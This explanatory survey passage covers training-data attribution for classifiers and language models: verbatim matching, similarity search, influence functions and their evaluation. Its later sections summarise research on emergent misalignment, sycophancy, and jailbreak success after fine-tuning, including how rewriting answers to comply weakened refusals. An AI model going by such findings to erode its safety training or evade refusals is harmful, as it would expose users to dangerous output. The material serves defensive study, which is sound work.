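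BM25's result is more persuasive, because long gradients can't produce a high score by accident. At +22 dB, the error is only 0.6% of the target's squared length. Texts that share most of their words with the new one probably have gradients of similar length and direction, and some may be near-copies. Combining BM25 with coverage raised the score by almost 8 dB, so repetition among the top ten seems to have lowered it substantially. For DataInf and LESS, coverage raised the scores by only 2 to 3 dB and left them far below random.

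The study shows that the highest-ranked examples had unusually long gradients, even though the ranking was meant to reduce the effect of length. It is still unclear whether these examples explain the answers worse than random texts do. A fairer test would either let the weights take any non-negative value or first scale all the gradients to the same length, and it would report each method's scores separately.

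### Preparing a selection for a reader

Suppose a hospital's program will cite five of 10,000 training scans for each new diagnosis. Before anyone uses it, a developer can work through these steps:

1. Choose the score according to the caption: the cosine or distance in the last hidden layer for a claim about similarity, and influence for a claim about support, or RelatIF if the examples should be specific to this case.
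2. Run the program on 1,000 earlier scans and count how often it cites each training scan. That makes 5,000 citations, so a scan that appears 300 times has been cited for almost a third of the patients. It may have an unusually long gradient or a wrong label, and the developer should inspect it before switching to a cosine.
3. Merge near-copies into one entry and show how many there are, as in "this scan and three very similar ones".
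4. Reserve one of the five places for the strongest example with a different label, and mark it as such. For a similarity score, this is the closest scan with another label. For influence, it is the differently labelled scan with the most negative score.
5. Show the predicted probability of each cited scan's own label. A doctor can then see whether the model had learned that case well or was still getting it wrong.
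6. Compare the selection with five scans chosen at random from those with the same label. If colleagues who don't know which is which find the random five equally relevant, the score is adding little for the reader, even if it measures something real about the model.

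## Tracing a language model's output to its training text

A classifier makes one prediction about a scan, but a language model makes a separate prediction for each token it writes. Influence methods usually add up the losses on these tokens, so a training passage's score is the sum of its effects on all of them. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". A training passage about Prague, the capital of the Czech Republic, might have an influence of +0.9 on the first five words together and −0.1 on "Warsaw". Its total of +0.8 could put it near the top of the list of influential passages, even though it makes "Warsaw", the word the user cares about, less likely. A developer can avoid this by calculating influence on "Warsaw" alone.

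The training data is also far larger than a hospital's archive of scans. A model with eight billion parameters may have learned from 11 billion passages, and few developers have the computing power to calculate a gradient for each. Most therefore narrow the search first, either by drawing a random sample or by keeping only passages that share words with the query. Both methods can miss passages that affected the output. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, drew 5 million sentences at random from a corpus of 146 million. If 30 sentences in that corpus state a fact, a sample of that size has a 35% chance of containing none of them. A filter based on shared words would keep those sentences, but it may discard a passage that affected the answer without sharing its vocabulary.

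Tracing tools search for different things, so their results justify different captions. A verbatim match can be captioned "these words also appear in this document", and a similarity score can be captioned "this passage resembles the answer". Only an influence score could justify the caption "training on this passage made the answer more likely".

### Verbatim matches

*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that looks for exact matches in the full training data of three OLMo language models, from pretraining to the final stages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, lists its steps:

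1. Split the response into tokens.
2. From each token that starts a word, find the longest run of tokens that also appears somewhere in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break a word or include a delimiter.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The search uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase among four trillion positions takes only about 42 comparisons. OLMoTrace takes 4.5 seconds on average to trace a response of about 450 tokens.

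In the review's example, a model writes a short biography of Celine Dion, and one of the matches is "Born on March 30, 1968, in". That phrase could come from the biography of anyone born on that day, so a reader has to open the document to see whether it is about Dion. Even if it is, the match doesn't show that the model learned the date there. When hundreds of documents contain the same phrase, deleting the few on display probably wouldn't change the model's output. *OLMoTrace* claims only that users can explore where a model may have learned certain word sequences.

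Exact matching also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers. If "total = price * count" becomes "sum = cost * n", only the symbols still match, and those appear in many programs. OLMoTrace did better than a method that compares sets of short fingerprints on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier, but it did worse by 30 to 45 points on snippets of more than 15 tokens. The scores are on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source near the top. A verbatim search would therefore often miss a program copied with renamed variables, whether a person or a model made the copy.

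The matches may also lie in parts of a response that the user didn't ask about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. The researchers conclude that the overlap is concentrated in the reasoning around the judgment. But a decision presumably takes far fewer tokens than the reasoning before it, so it would contain a small share of the matches even if they were equally common everywhere. A better measure would be the percentage of tokens in each part that match. Even then, a verbatim match for a word such as "acceptable" would explain very little about why the model chose it.

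### Passages that resemble the response

A search by similarity can find passages that share no exact wording with the response. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe such a search for Steerling-8B, a language model that their company, Guide Labs, designed to be easier to interpret. It works as follows:

1. Cut the training text into about 11 billion passages, typically of around 150 tokens for web text and 256 for mathematics and code.
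2. Run each passage through a separate text-embedding model, which turns it into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and store the vectors.
3. Cut the response into passages too, run each through Steerling-8B, and average the hidden vectors of its tokens. This gives 4,096 numbers.
4. Use a small converter network to turn these into 1,024 numbers that are comparable with the stored vectors.
5. Return the stored passages with the highest cosine similarity.

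At full precision, the stored vectors would take 45 terabytes. Madsen and colleagues compress each one from 4,096 bytes to 64, which reduces the index to 808 gigabytes. To check how compression affects retrieval, they searched for 1,000 passages already in the index, and 96.8% appeared among their own top ten results. This is good evidence that the compressed index can still find a stored passage, but the test doesn't cover the converter or the relevance of the other nine results.

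The converter weakens any claim about which texts Steerling-8B represents as similar, because Madsen and colleagues trained it to reproduce the vector that the embedding model gives for the same text. With a perfect converter, the search would return exactly the passages that the embedding model would find on its own, and a person's essay with the same wording would get the same list. The results therefore depend less on Steerling-8B as the converter improves. They are also a doubtful substitute for influence, because Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between rankings from text embeddings and rankings from gradients.

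Madsen and colleagues call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". A few months earlier, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a post on the company's website, had made a stronger claim, that the system traces a response to the specific training documents "that shaped it". In one example, the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th US president appears with passages about Abraham Lincoln. The post interprets this as a sign that knowledge of presidents comes from many overlapping sources. That may be true, but the same passages would appear if the model had learned about Obama entirely from biographies of him and the search happened to rank the Lincoln pages higher.

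A fairer test of such a search needs cases with a known source. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, builds one from 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles. Because the facts are made up, a model can't have learned them elsewhere. The test also includes decoy documents on the same topic that leave out the answer. A search that only recognises topics would rank them about as high as the true source.

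### The first influence studies on language models

In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues brought EK-FAC to language models, studying models with up to 52 billion parameters. To limit computation, they filtered candidate passages by shared words or scored many queries in one pass over the data. In small models, the most influential passages mostly shared words with the query, while in larger ones the connection was often more abstract. However, a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query's. These findings rest largely on reading the top-ranked passages, without retraining a model to test whether those passages mattered.

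Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the documents that influenced models' answers to factual questions with those that influenced their answers to simple mathematical ones. They used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. Each factual question mostly had its own influential documents, whereas a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same type. The influential documents for the mathematical questions seldom contained the answer itself, but many showed how to reach it with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from these documents rather than simply storing solutions.

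The results for facts were less clear. Sindlinger and colleagues report that a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. If models learn facts by reading statements of them, such documents should rank near the top.

Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, compares compressed gradients after adjusting them for curvature. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text without subsampling. BM25, which matches text only by shared words, was better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the model's prediction. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) had earlier fine-tuned a model on facts it hadn't learned, and also found BM25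 better than TracIn at retrieving the relevant examples.

BM25's success counts against influence scores only if the model learned a fact from the passages that state it. Chang and colleagues think that the passages stating a fact can differ from those the model learned it from, and their results give some support to this. But researchers could explain away almost any bad ranking by saying that the model learned the fact elsewhere. To settle the matter, they need to know which passages the model learned from.

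### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues approached this by training pairs of language models. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and remove every sentence that contains it from a copy of the training data.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on the filtered copy. Keep only the test cases that the full model gets right and the filtered one gets wrong, since the removed sentences should be what made the difference.
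3. For each of these cases, rank the training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten come from the removed set. This share is the top-ten precision.

They tested four English constructions with small GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The table gives results for the largest amount of data. The last column is for K-FAC, which did best on all four constructions.

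| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top-ten precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

TrackStar's precision ranged from 15% to 78%, and plain gradient cosine's from 12% to 77%. BM25 found the sentences with "himself" and similar words 100% of the time. Sindlinger and colleagues had identified those sentences by those words, so a word search was almost certain to find them, and its perfect score is not evidence of how the model learned the construction.

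K-FAC's other results for this construction were often relevant too. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" counts as a miss in the precision figure because it contains no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn that a masculine pronoun goes with "boy".

The 30% may also be low because some of the test cases arose by chance. Of the 1,000 "himself" pairs, the full model got 354 right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 103 right that the full model got wrong. Removing evidence shouldn't improve a model's grammar, and the two models saw their data in different orders, so many of these 103 reversals may be due to chance. If so, perhaps a hundred of the 354 cases are too, and there is no reason to expect the removed sentences at the top of the list for those. The 86% for the "there are few" construction comes from cases less affected by chance, since the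 full model did better on 69 pairs and the filtered model on only one.

More worryingly, for "himself" and for the question "Which girls ran?", precision was only slightly higher on cases that passed the second step than on other cases. The gap should be large if the scores mainly reflected what the model had learned from the removed sentences, so this result suggests that the scores partly detect resemblance between sentences, whether or not the model learned anything from it.

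### Asking why one word and not another

All these precision figures use a ranking that requires both sentences of a pair. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. They call this difference the influence contrast. With invented scores, two training sentences might compare as follows:

| Training sentence | Influence on "The boy hurt himself" | Influence on "The boy hurt herself" | Contrast |
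|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt his knee | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The king blamed himself | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.20** |

The sentence about the knee has the higher influence on the correct sentence, but mostly because it contains "The boy hurt", which both versions share. Subtracting the influence on the incorrect version removes the effect of those shared words and leaves the influence that favours "himself" over "herself".

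Someone who asks about a model's answer usually has no second sentence whose influence scores can be subtracted, so Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked by influence on the correct sentence alone. For "There are few cars", "Which girls ran?" and facts, this gave fairly similar results. For "himself" and "anymore", it found far fewer of the relevant sentences, so 30% overstates what a user would get from an ordinary list. When the model's answer has an obvious alternative, such as "Kraków" instead of "Warsaw", a developer can calculate influence for both and rank the passages by the difference.

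### Facts and single mentions

To test knowledge of facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings of the question. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on a general collection of openly licensed text. They then removed the sentences that mention both entities of each learned fact. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that mention only one of the two.

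Top-ten precision was at most 35% on the general collection and 26% on Wikipedia. Among K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia, 66% of sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. So if a user asks why the model connects Paris with France, most of the cited sentences will mention only one of them.

These figures would probably be lower in a search of all of Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues kept every sentence that supports a fact but only 5 million of the 196 million other sentences. The full corpus has about 39 times as many sentences that could push a supporting sentence out of the top ten.

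Still, a passage that mentions only one of a fact's two entities is not always an error. The Wikipedia model learned 659 of the 3,221 facts that were reasonably well supported by its training data. After the removal, the second model still got 398 of these right, or 60%. It must have done so without the sentences that mention both entities, apart from any that the filter missed. In a multiple-choice test, a model can do this by favouring common names. If it has seen "Paris" thousands of times, it may choose it over less familiar cities without having learned much about France.

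The removal also corrected some answers. For 158 facts, the filtered model was right where the full one had been wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, eliminated a strong rival answer, so the model chose "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Sentences about one city can therefore affect answers to questions about another. They also cite Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), who removed only the sentences that mention both entities in a fact and found that this only partly suppressed the learning of facts. Sentences that mention just one of the entities must have contributed to the rest, or the models must have guessed from related facts.

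The scoring rule also works against the influence methods. A sentence that mentions only one entity counts as a miss, even when Sindlinger and colleagues removed it along with the sentences that mention both. For those facts, the experiment doesn't show which removal made the model lose the answer.

But some of the cited sentences look like errors. About 22% of the top ten were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which makes the score a cosine. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), where the first number represents the city's name. The fragment's gradient is (0.5, 0.1), and a long sentence stating the fact has gradient (3, 4).

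| Training sentence | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment with the city's name | 0.5 | **0.98** |
| Long sentence that states the fact | **3.0** | 0.60 |

One training step on the long sentence would lower the query's loss six times as much as a step on the fragment, but cosine similarity ranks the fragment first because the fragment contains almost nothing except the name. Cosine similarity, the usual remedy for very long gradients, therefore favours fragments from which the model can have learned very little.

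The low precision for facts therefore has at least two causes. Single mentions probably did help the model choose the right answer, so citing them is partly correct. The date lines mostly reflect how the method scales gradients. To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to retrain the model without the cited single mentions, then retrain it without the same number of joint mentions, and compare the results. All the models in this study were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed for each amount of data. The balance may differ in a model with a hundred times as many parameters, since earlier studies found more abstract connections at larger scales.

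### Answer format and task

Gradients can also match because two answers have the same format. This is hard to separate from a match in content in ordinary test sets, because general-knowledge questions tend to be multiple-choice and programming questions tend to have code as their answers. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied format and content independently. They took five sets of questions, covering trivia, reading comprehension, arithmetic, science and the behaviour of code, and rewrote each in seven answer formats. Two formats ask for a judgment (true/false and yes/no), four ask for a choice among options (A–D, 1–4, W–Z and a–d), and one asks for JSON, a structured data format. They used 64 questions from each of the resulting 35 datasets.

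For every question, they calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parts of the network that store the vocabulary, so that two answers couldn't match just because they contain the same token. They then averaged the cosine over all pairs of questions from two datasets and corrected the result for noise, by dividing it by

√(average cosine within the first dataset × average cosine within the second).

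For example, if the average between two datasets is 0.02 and the averages within them are 0.04 and 0.0625, the square root of the product of the two within-dataset averages is 0.05, and the corrected value is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks in the same kind of format, but about 0 between datasets with the same task in different kinds of format, no higher than for datasets that shared neither. This held across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and at every stage of training that Kim and colleagues checked, starting after only a billion tokens. A gradient method therefore places a trivia question with the answer "B" closer to an arithmetic question with the answer "C" than to another trivia question with the answer "true".

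That is strong evidence about whole datasets, but content could matter more in individual matches than the average suggests. Comparing two sets of 64 questions gives 4,096 pairs, and only 64 of those pairs contain the same question twice. If those 64 had a cosine of 0.3 and all the others had 0, the average before correction would be only 0.005. The gradients for one question in two formats might therefore be similar without noticeably raising the average. Hinterleitner and colleagues' test with paraphrased prompts also suggests that gradients can be used to identify individual examples, at least when the answer stays the same.

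Kim and colleagues also examined the examples that LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data, selected from a pool of 270,000. The developers of LESS had published its selections for three target tests.

| Target test | Its answer format | Share of that format among selected examples, relative to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | A single letter | 3.7 times |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | Step-by-step reasoning | 2.4 times |
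| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | A short answer | 1.9 times |

The influence scores can still be correct, because training on examples with single-letter answers can make a model better at a test that requires single letters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format often improves test results, but their findings undermine the claim that the selected examples teach the knowledge or reasoning that the test measures.

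The experiment concerns fine-tuning examples, in which the answer is separate from the question and often only a token long. Kim and colleagues point out that studies of pretraining documents, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, address a different case. A passage from a web page has no separate answer format, and its gradient combines predictions for hundreds of words. The date lines from Wikipedia suggest that format may matter there too, but the figures of 0.4 and 0 don't apply to pretraining documents.

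### Reading a list of influential passages

Suppose a developer has the ten training passages that most influenced the answer "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". Two mention both Poland and Warsaw, seven mention only one of them, and one says that Lima is the capital of Peru. The list doesn't show that the model learned the fact from the first two. Nor does it show that the passage about Peru was included by mistake, since that passage may well have made the phrase "is the capital of" more likely.

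To help separate these effects, the developer can calculate influence for an answer in the same format about something else, such as "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi". Passages that rank high for both answers are probably there because of their shared wording. Ranking by the contrast with "The capital of Poland is Kraków" should then move the passages that specifically favour Warsaw up the list. If the model originally answered with a letter, the developer can also repeat the calculation with the answer written as a sentence and see which passages still rank high.

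If the user wants a source that confirms the answer, BM25 is the better tool, because it retrieves passages about Poland, Warsaw and capitals. Its results belong under a separate heading, such as "training passages that mention this fact". A reader can check the answer against those passages, but they don't show that the model relied on them.

The difference matters more when money or blame depends on the list. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to unfair payments to authors or unwarranted blame. If a company paid publishers for each appearance in a top ten, a site full of date lines might earn more than an encyclopedia that explains the fact. The opposite problem arises when thousands of sites repeat a sentence, because each copy may have almost no effect of its own.

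Retraining a large language model without ten passages takes far too much compute, but the one-step training test that Schoenegger and Roth used takes much less. The developer can train the model for one step on each passage and check whether "Warsaw" becomes more likely than it does after a step on a random passage of the same length. If the cited passages don't raise the word's probability more than the random ones, they don't belong in the explanation. If they do, training on them strengthens the answer in the finished model, but the model may have learned it from other text months earlier in training.

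## Finding faulty data and the sources of unwanted behaviour

A developer who knows which training examples support a wrong prediction can correct or delete them and train the model again. Retraining also tests the explanation, because changing the cited examples should do more than changing the same number of random ones. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the wrong prediction or unwanted behaviour and decide how to measure it. A behaviour needs many test cases, and some of them should play no part in the ranking.
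2. Rank the training examples by influence or similarity.
3. Inspect the top of the list, mixed with random examples, without knowing which are which.
4. Correct, delete or rewrite the faulty examples.
5. Retrain with several random seeds and measure again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with random examples, and with examples chosen by a cheaper method.

### Mislabelled examples

A developer can look for wrong labels without starting from a particular prediction by measuring each example's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. Self-influence estimates how much worse the model would do on an example without having trained on it. If the model matches a scan's label only because it trained on that scan, the scan has high self-influence, and a likely reason is that the label is wrong. Koh and Liang proposed using influence functions to detect errors in datasets, and Pruthi and colleagues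 later used TracIn for the same purpose.

Ranking by loss is an obvious alternative that takes less computation, since a model usually does badly on wrong labels. In a least-squares model, the influence function's estimate of self-influence is exactly twice the loss times the leverage, so the two rankings differ only through leverage. In the house example, with prices in thousands of euros, the 150 m² sale has the largest loss (30,625), but its leverage is only 0.20, which gives a self-influence of about 12,400. The 50 m² sale has half the loss but a leverage of 0.53, so it ranks first by estimated self-influence, at about 16,500. Retraining without each sale instead ranks the 300 m² sale first. Removing it raises its own loss by about 71,400, because including it in training had pulled the model's fit towards it and made the misfit look smaller.

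A third method is to check whether an example's nearest neighbours have a different label. The table compares the three methods on four invented scans. Self-influence here is the dot product of the scan's last-layer gradient with itself, which leaves out the Hessian. The unusual scan's hidden vector has length 2, and the others have length 1. The neighbours come from a middle layer.

| Scan | Probability of its recorded label | Loss | Self-influence | Neighbours with another label |
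|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, not learned | 0.10 | **2.30** | 1.62 | **5 of 5** |
| Wrong label, memorised | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 | **5 of 5** |
| Right label, unusual scan | 0.20 | 1.61 | **5.12** | 2 of 5 |
| Wrong label, shared by a whole batch | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 |

Loss and self-influence both miss the memorised error. TracIn might catch it by including an earlier checkpoint. If the model gave the wrong label a probability of only 0.10 at that checkpoint, the scan's self-influence there was 1.62. A neighbour search catches the error in the middle layer but might not in the last one, because memorising the wrong label has probably moved the scan's hidden vector towards those of other scans with that label.

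Self-influence ranks the unusual scan first, although its label is right. Deleting everything at the top of the list would remove some rare cases that the model needs, so a person should check each example before deleting it. None of the three methods finds the last error, where a clinic labelled a whole batch of similar scans wrongly, because the wrong labels are consistent with one another. To find it, the developer needs outside information, such as biopsy results.

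In a set of 10,000 scans with 300 wrong labels, checking 300 scans at random should find about nine errors. If checking the 300 scans with the highest self-influence finds 200 errors and checking the 300 with the highest loss finds 195, self-influence is much better than chance, but its gradient calculations have added almost nothing over loss. Published tests usually plant errors so that the researchers know which labels are wrong. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) tests influence methods on noisy versions of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. It proposes evaluating a method by its noise detection rate instead of by retraining. This saves a lot of computation, but planted errors may be easier to find than a mistake a clinic makes consistently. A method can also be good at finding wrong labels but poor at explaining a given prediction. Ranking by loss, for example,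 gives the same list for every prediction.

Finding and removing errors may improve a model only slightly. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* filtered noisy data for a reward model, which learns to score answers according to people's preferences. Accuracy rose by 1.5% after retraining. A developer needs to test several seeds and compare the result with random removal before crediting such a small gain to the influence ranking.

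### Misleading regularities in text

A model can learn unwanted patterns from its training data even when every label is correct. An artefact is a regularity in the training data that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the link between colour words and contradiction that Rajani and colleagues suspected from a sentence pair's nearest neighbours. In 2020, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov proposed using influence functions to find artefacts in text data. They found that the most influential examples often share many words with the test input, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues noted in *Concept Influence* (2026).

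That finding has two possible explanations. The model may rely on shared words, which would be a fault in what it has learned, or the influence score may be higher for texts with shared words whatever the model has learned. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from a list of cited examples.

To investigate a suspected artefact, a developer can start by counting how often it appears in the most influential training examples. Suppose eight of the ten most influential sentence pairs mention a colour, compared with 30% of all training pairs with the same label. Ten random pairs would include eight or more that mention a colour only about 0.2% of the time. But if the test sentence also mentions a colour, a word search such as BM25 would return pairs with colours too, so the developer should compare the list with BM25's results as well as with random pairs. The developer can then change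 the colour words in new test sentences and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the model relies on those words, and the developer can add training pairs in which colours appear equally often with every label.

Retraining may replace one artefact with another, as seemed to happen when Rajani and colleagues added edited sentence pairs. The developer should therefore measure accuracy on many kinds of sentence, not only the kind that prompted the repair.

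### Replacing a test answer with a direction

Unwanted behaviour in a language model, such as flattery, is harder to trace than a wrong label because it can appear in many different answers. If a developer calculates influence on one flattering answer about a poem, many of the most influential training examples may simply be about poems.

Concept Influence, which Kowal and colleagues proposed in February 2026, replaces the loss on the test answer with a measure of the trait. The developer finds a direction *v* that represents the trait in a hidden layer, for instance by training a simple classifier to separate the hidden vectors of flattering texts from those of neutral ones. The dot product of *v* with an answer's hidden vector measures how strongly the answer shows the trait. The influence formula stays the same, except that the gradient of this dot product replaces the gradient of the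 answer's loss.

For example, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden vector (1, 2), so the trait has a strength of 2.2. Suppose training on one example would move the hidden vector to (1.5, 2.5). This raises the strength to 2.9, so the example has a positive influence on the trait. If training on another example would move the hidden vector from (1, 2) to (1.8, 1.4), the strength stays at 2.2 and that example has no influence on the trait, even if it makes some words of the answer more likely.

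Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They used four datasets (extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic), each half harmless and half bad. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking and retrained. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or flattering they were.

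Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four datasets and for both traits. On insecure code, according to their summary, a model fine-tuned on the full dataset had an "evil" score of about 1%, while one trained only on the most influential 10% to 20% of the data reached about 10%.

The tenfold rise is good evidence that the ranking found examples with a strong effect, but it exaggerates how precise the ranking is. Half of the full dataset is secure code, which may have lowered the score, and any method that could tell insecure code from secure code would remove most of it. Training on the same number of randomly chosen insecure examples would show how much the ranking adds. The rise is also not unique to Concept Influence, since several of the methods selected subsets that made models more "evil" than the full dataset did.

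They also tried two faster methods. Vector Filter takes the dot product of *v* with each training text's hidden vector. Projection Difference subtracts from this the dot product for the answer the model would have given by itself, so a text scores highly only if it would teach the model something new.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
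| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the two slower methods exclude the time spent estimating the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive the faster methods as approximations of Concept Influence by replacing both the Hessian and the matrix that connects the training text to the test input with identity matrices. This reduces Vector Filter to a similarity score, which finds texts that express the trait whether or not training on them would change the model. On the faulty arithmetic, where the training texts don't look evil, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples.

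Vector Filter did best, however, on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on English conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection in which 2% to 3% of the texts are toxic. Training on all the conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same 67 for instructions but 0.8 for "evil". Part of the difference may come from using so little data, since less training changes a model less. But the result is a strong reason to try Vector Filter, which takes 57 seconds, first when the unwanted texts look like the unwanted behaviour.

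### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

If influential examples cause a behaviour, deleting them should weaken it and giving them more weight should strengthen it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. The researchers used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 fine-tuning examples from Tülu 3, a public collection. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on 300 suitable refusals. They then selected the 1,600 examples that should most encourage abstention, which they call "helpful", and the 1,600 that should most discourage it, called "harmful".

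They retrained each model with one of these groups deleted, and again with that group's weight doubled. The results were unstable, no better than for random examples, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Other weights and group sizes didn't produce a consistent pattern.

Rewriting the same examples worked far better. Luo and colleagues kept each question but replaced its answer with a general statement saying that the model couldn't answer it. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the retrained models declined to answer.

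| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" rewritten | "Harmful" rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the "harmful" examples probably worked well in three of the models because many of these examples answer a question that the model should have declined. One asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original answer confidently compares them. Rewriting it replaces a bad example with a good one. However, the models also declined more questions that they should have answered. With the "harmful" examples rewritten, the share of OLMo2-7B's refusals that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%.

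Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene, even though reweighting doesn't show this. The comparison with random examples supports that conclusion. On the smallest model, influence functions also did better than TRAK, loss, gradient similarity and a direction for unanswerable questions. Luo and colleagues didn't compare them with BM25 or a language model asked to find doubtful questions with confident answers, either of which would be a natural choice for a developer with this aim.

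The scores explained the original behaviour poorly. An influence score predicts what happens when an example's weight changes, and the scores failed when tested on this. Rewriting succeeded, but that shows what the model could learn from the 1,600 questions with new answers, not what it had learned from the old answers. Luo and colleagues make this distinction.

They found much the same with refusals of dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals, OLMo2-7B scored 84.1% after training on the original data. Deleting the "helpful" examples and deleting the "harmful" ones both gave 82.5%, although the examples' scores predicted opposite effects, and deleting random examples gave 80.6%. Rewriting the answers in the "helpful" examples to comply lowered the HarmBench score to 41.6%, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 63.1%. Rewriting the "helpful" answers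 as refusals raised it only to 85.9% and made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Tracing lost safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make a model easier to talk into harmful answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 dataset for those responsible. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, removed the closest 20% and fine-tuned on the rest. To reduce computation, they used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, left out the Hessian and took gradients from only the last four blocks of layers. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

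The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The judge was a language model that rated every example for unsafe content.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed | Closest 20% by gradient removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | **37.0%** |
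| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | **30.3%** |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | **41.3%** |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | **7.0%** |

Gradient filtering did best every time, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, a fall from 47.7% to 37.0%. The gains were smaller, at 3 to 7 percentage points, against a second attack that spreads the request over a conversation.

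This comparison slightly understates how well the judge can do. When Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data removed for Llama 3.2, the judge did best at 10%, with a success rate of 35.0%, and made things worse beyond that. The fairer comparison is therefore between 30.3% and 35.0%. Gradient filtering also stopped helping when it removed 40% of the data, and the success rate rose back to 39.0%. When it removed 5%, the rate was 35.0%, a drop of three points that could be chance. This fits Luo and colleagues' result, since they never deleted more than 5% of their data, which also came from Tülu 3. A small deletion may not change a behaviour that depends on many examples, however good the ranking is.

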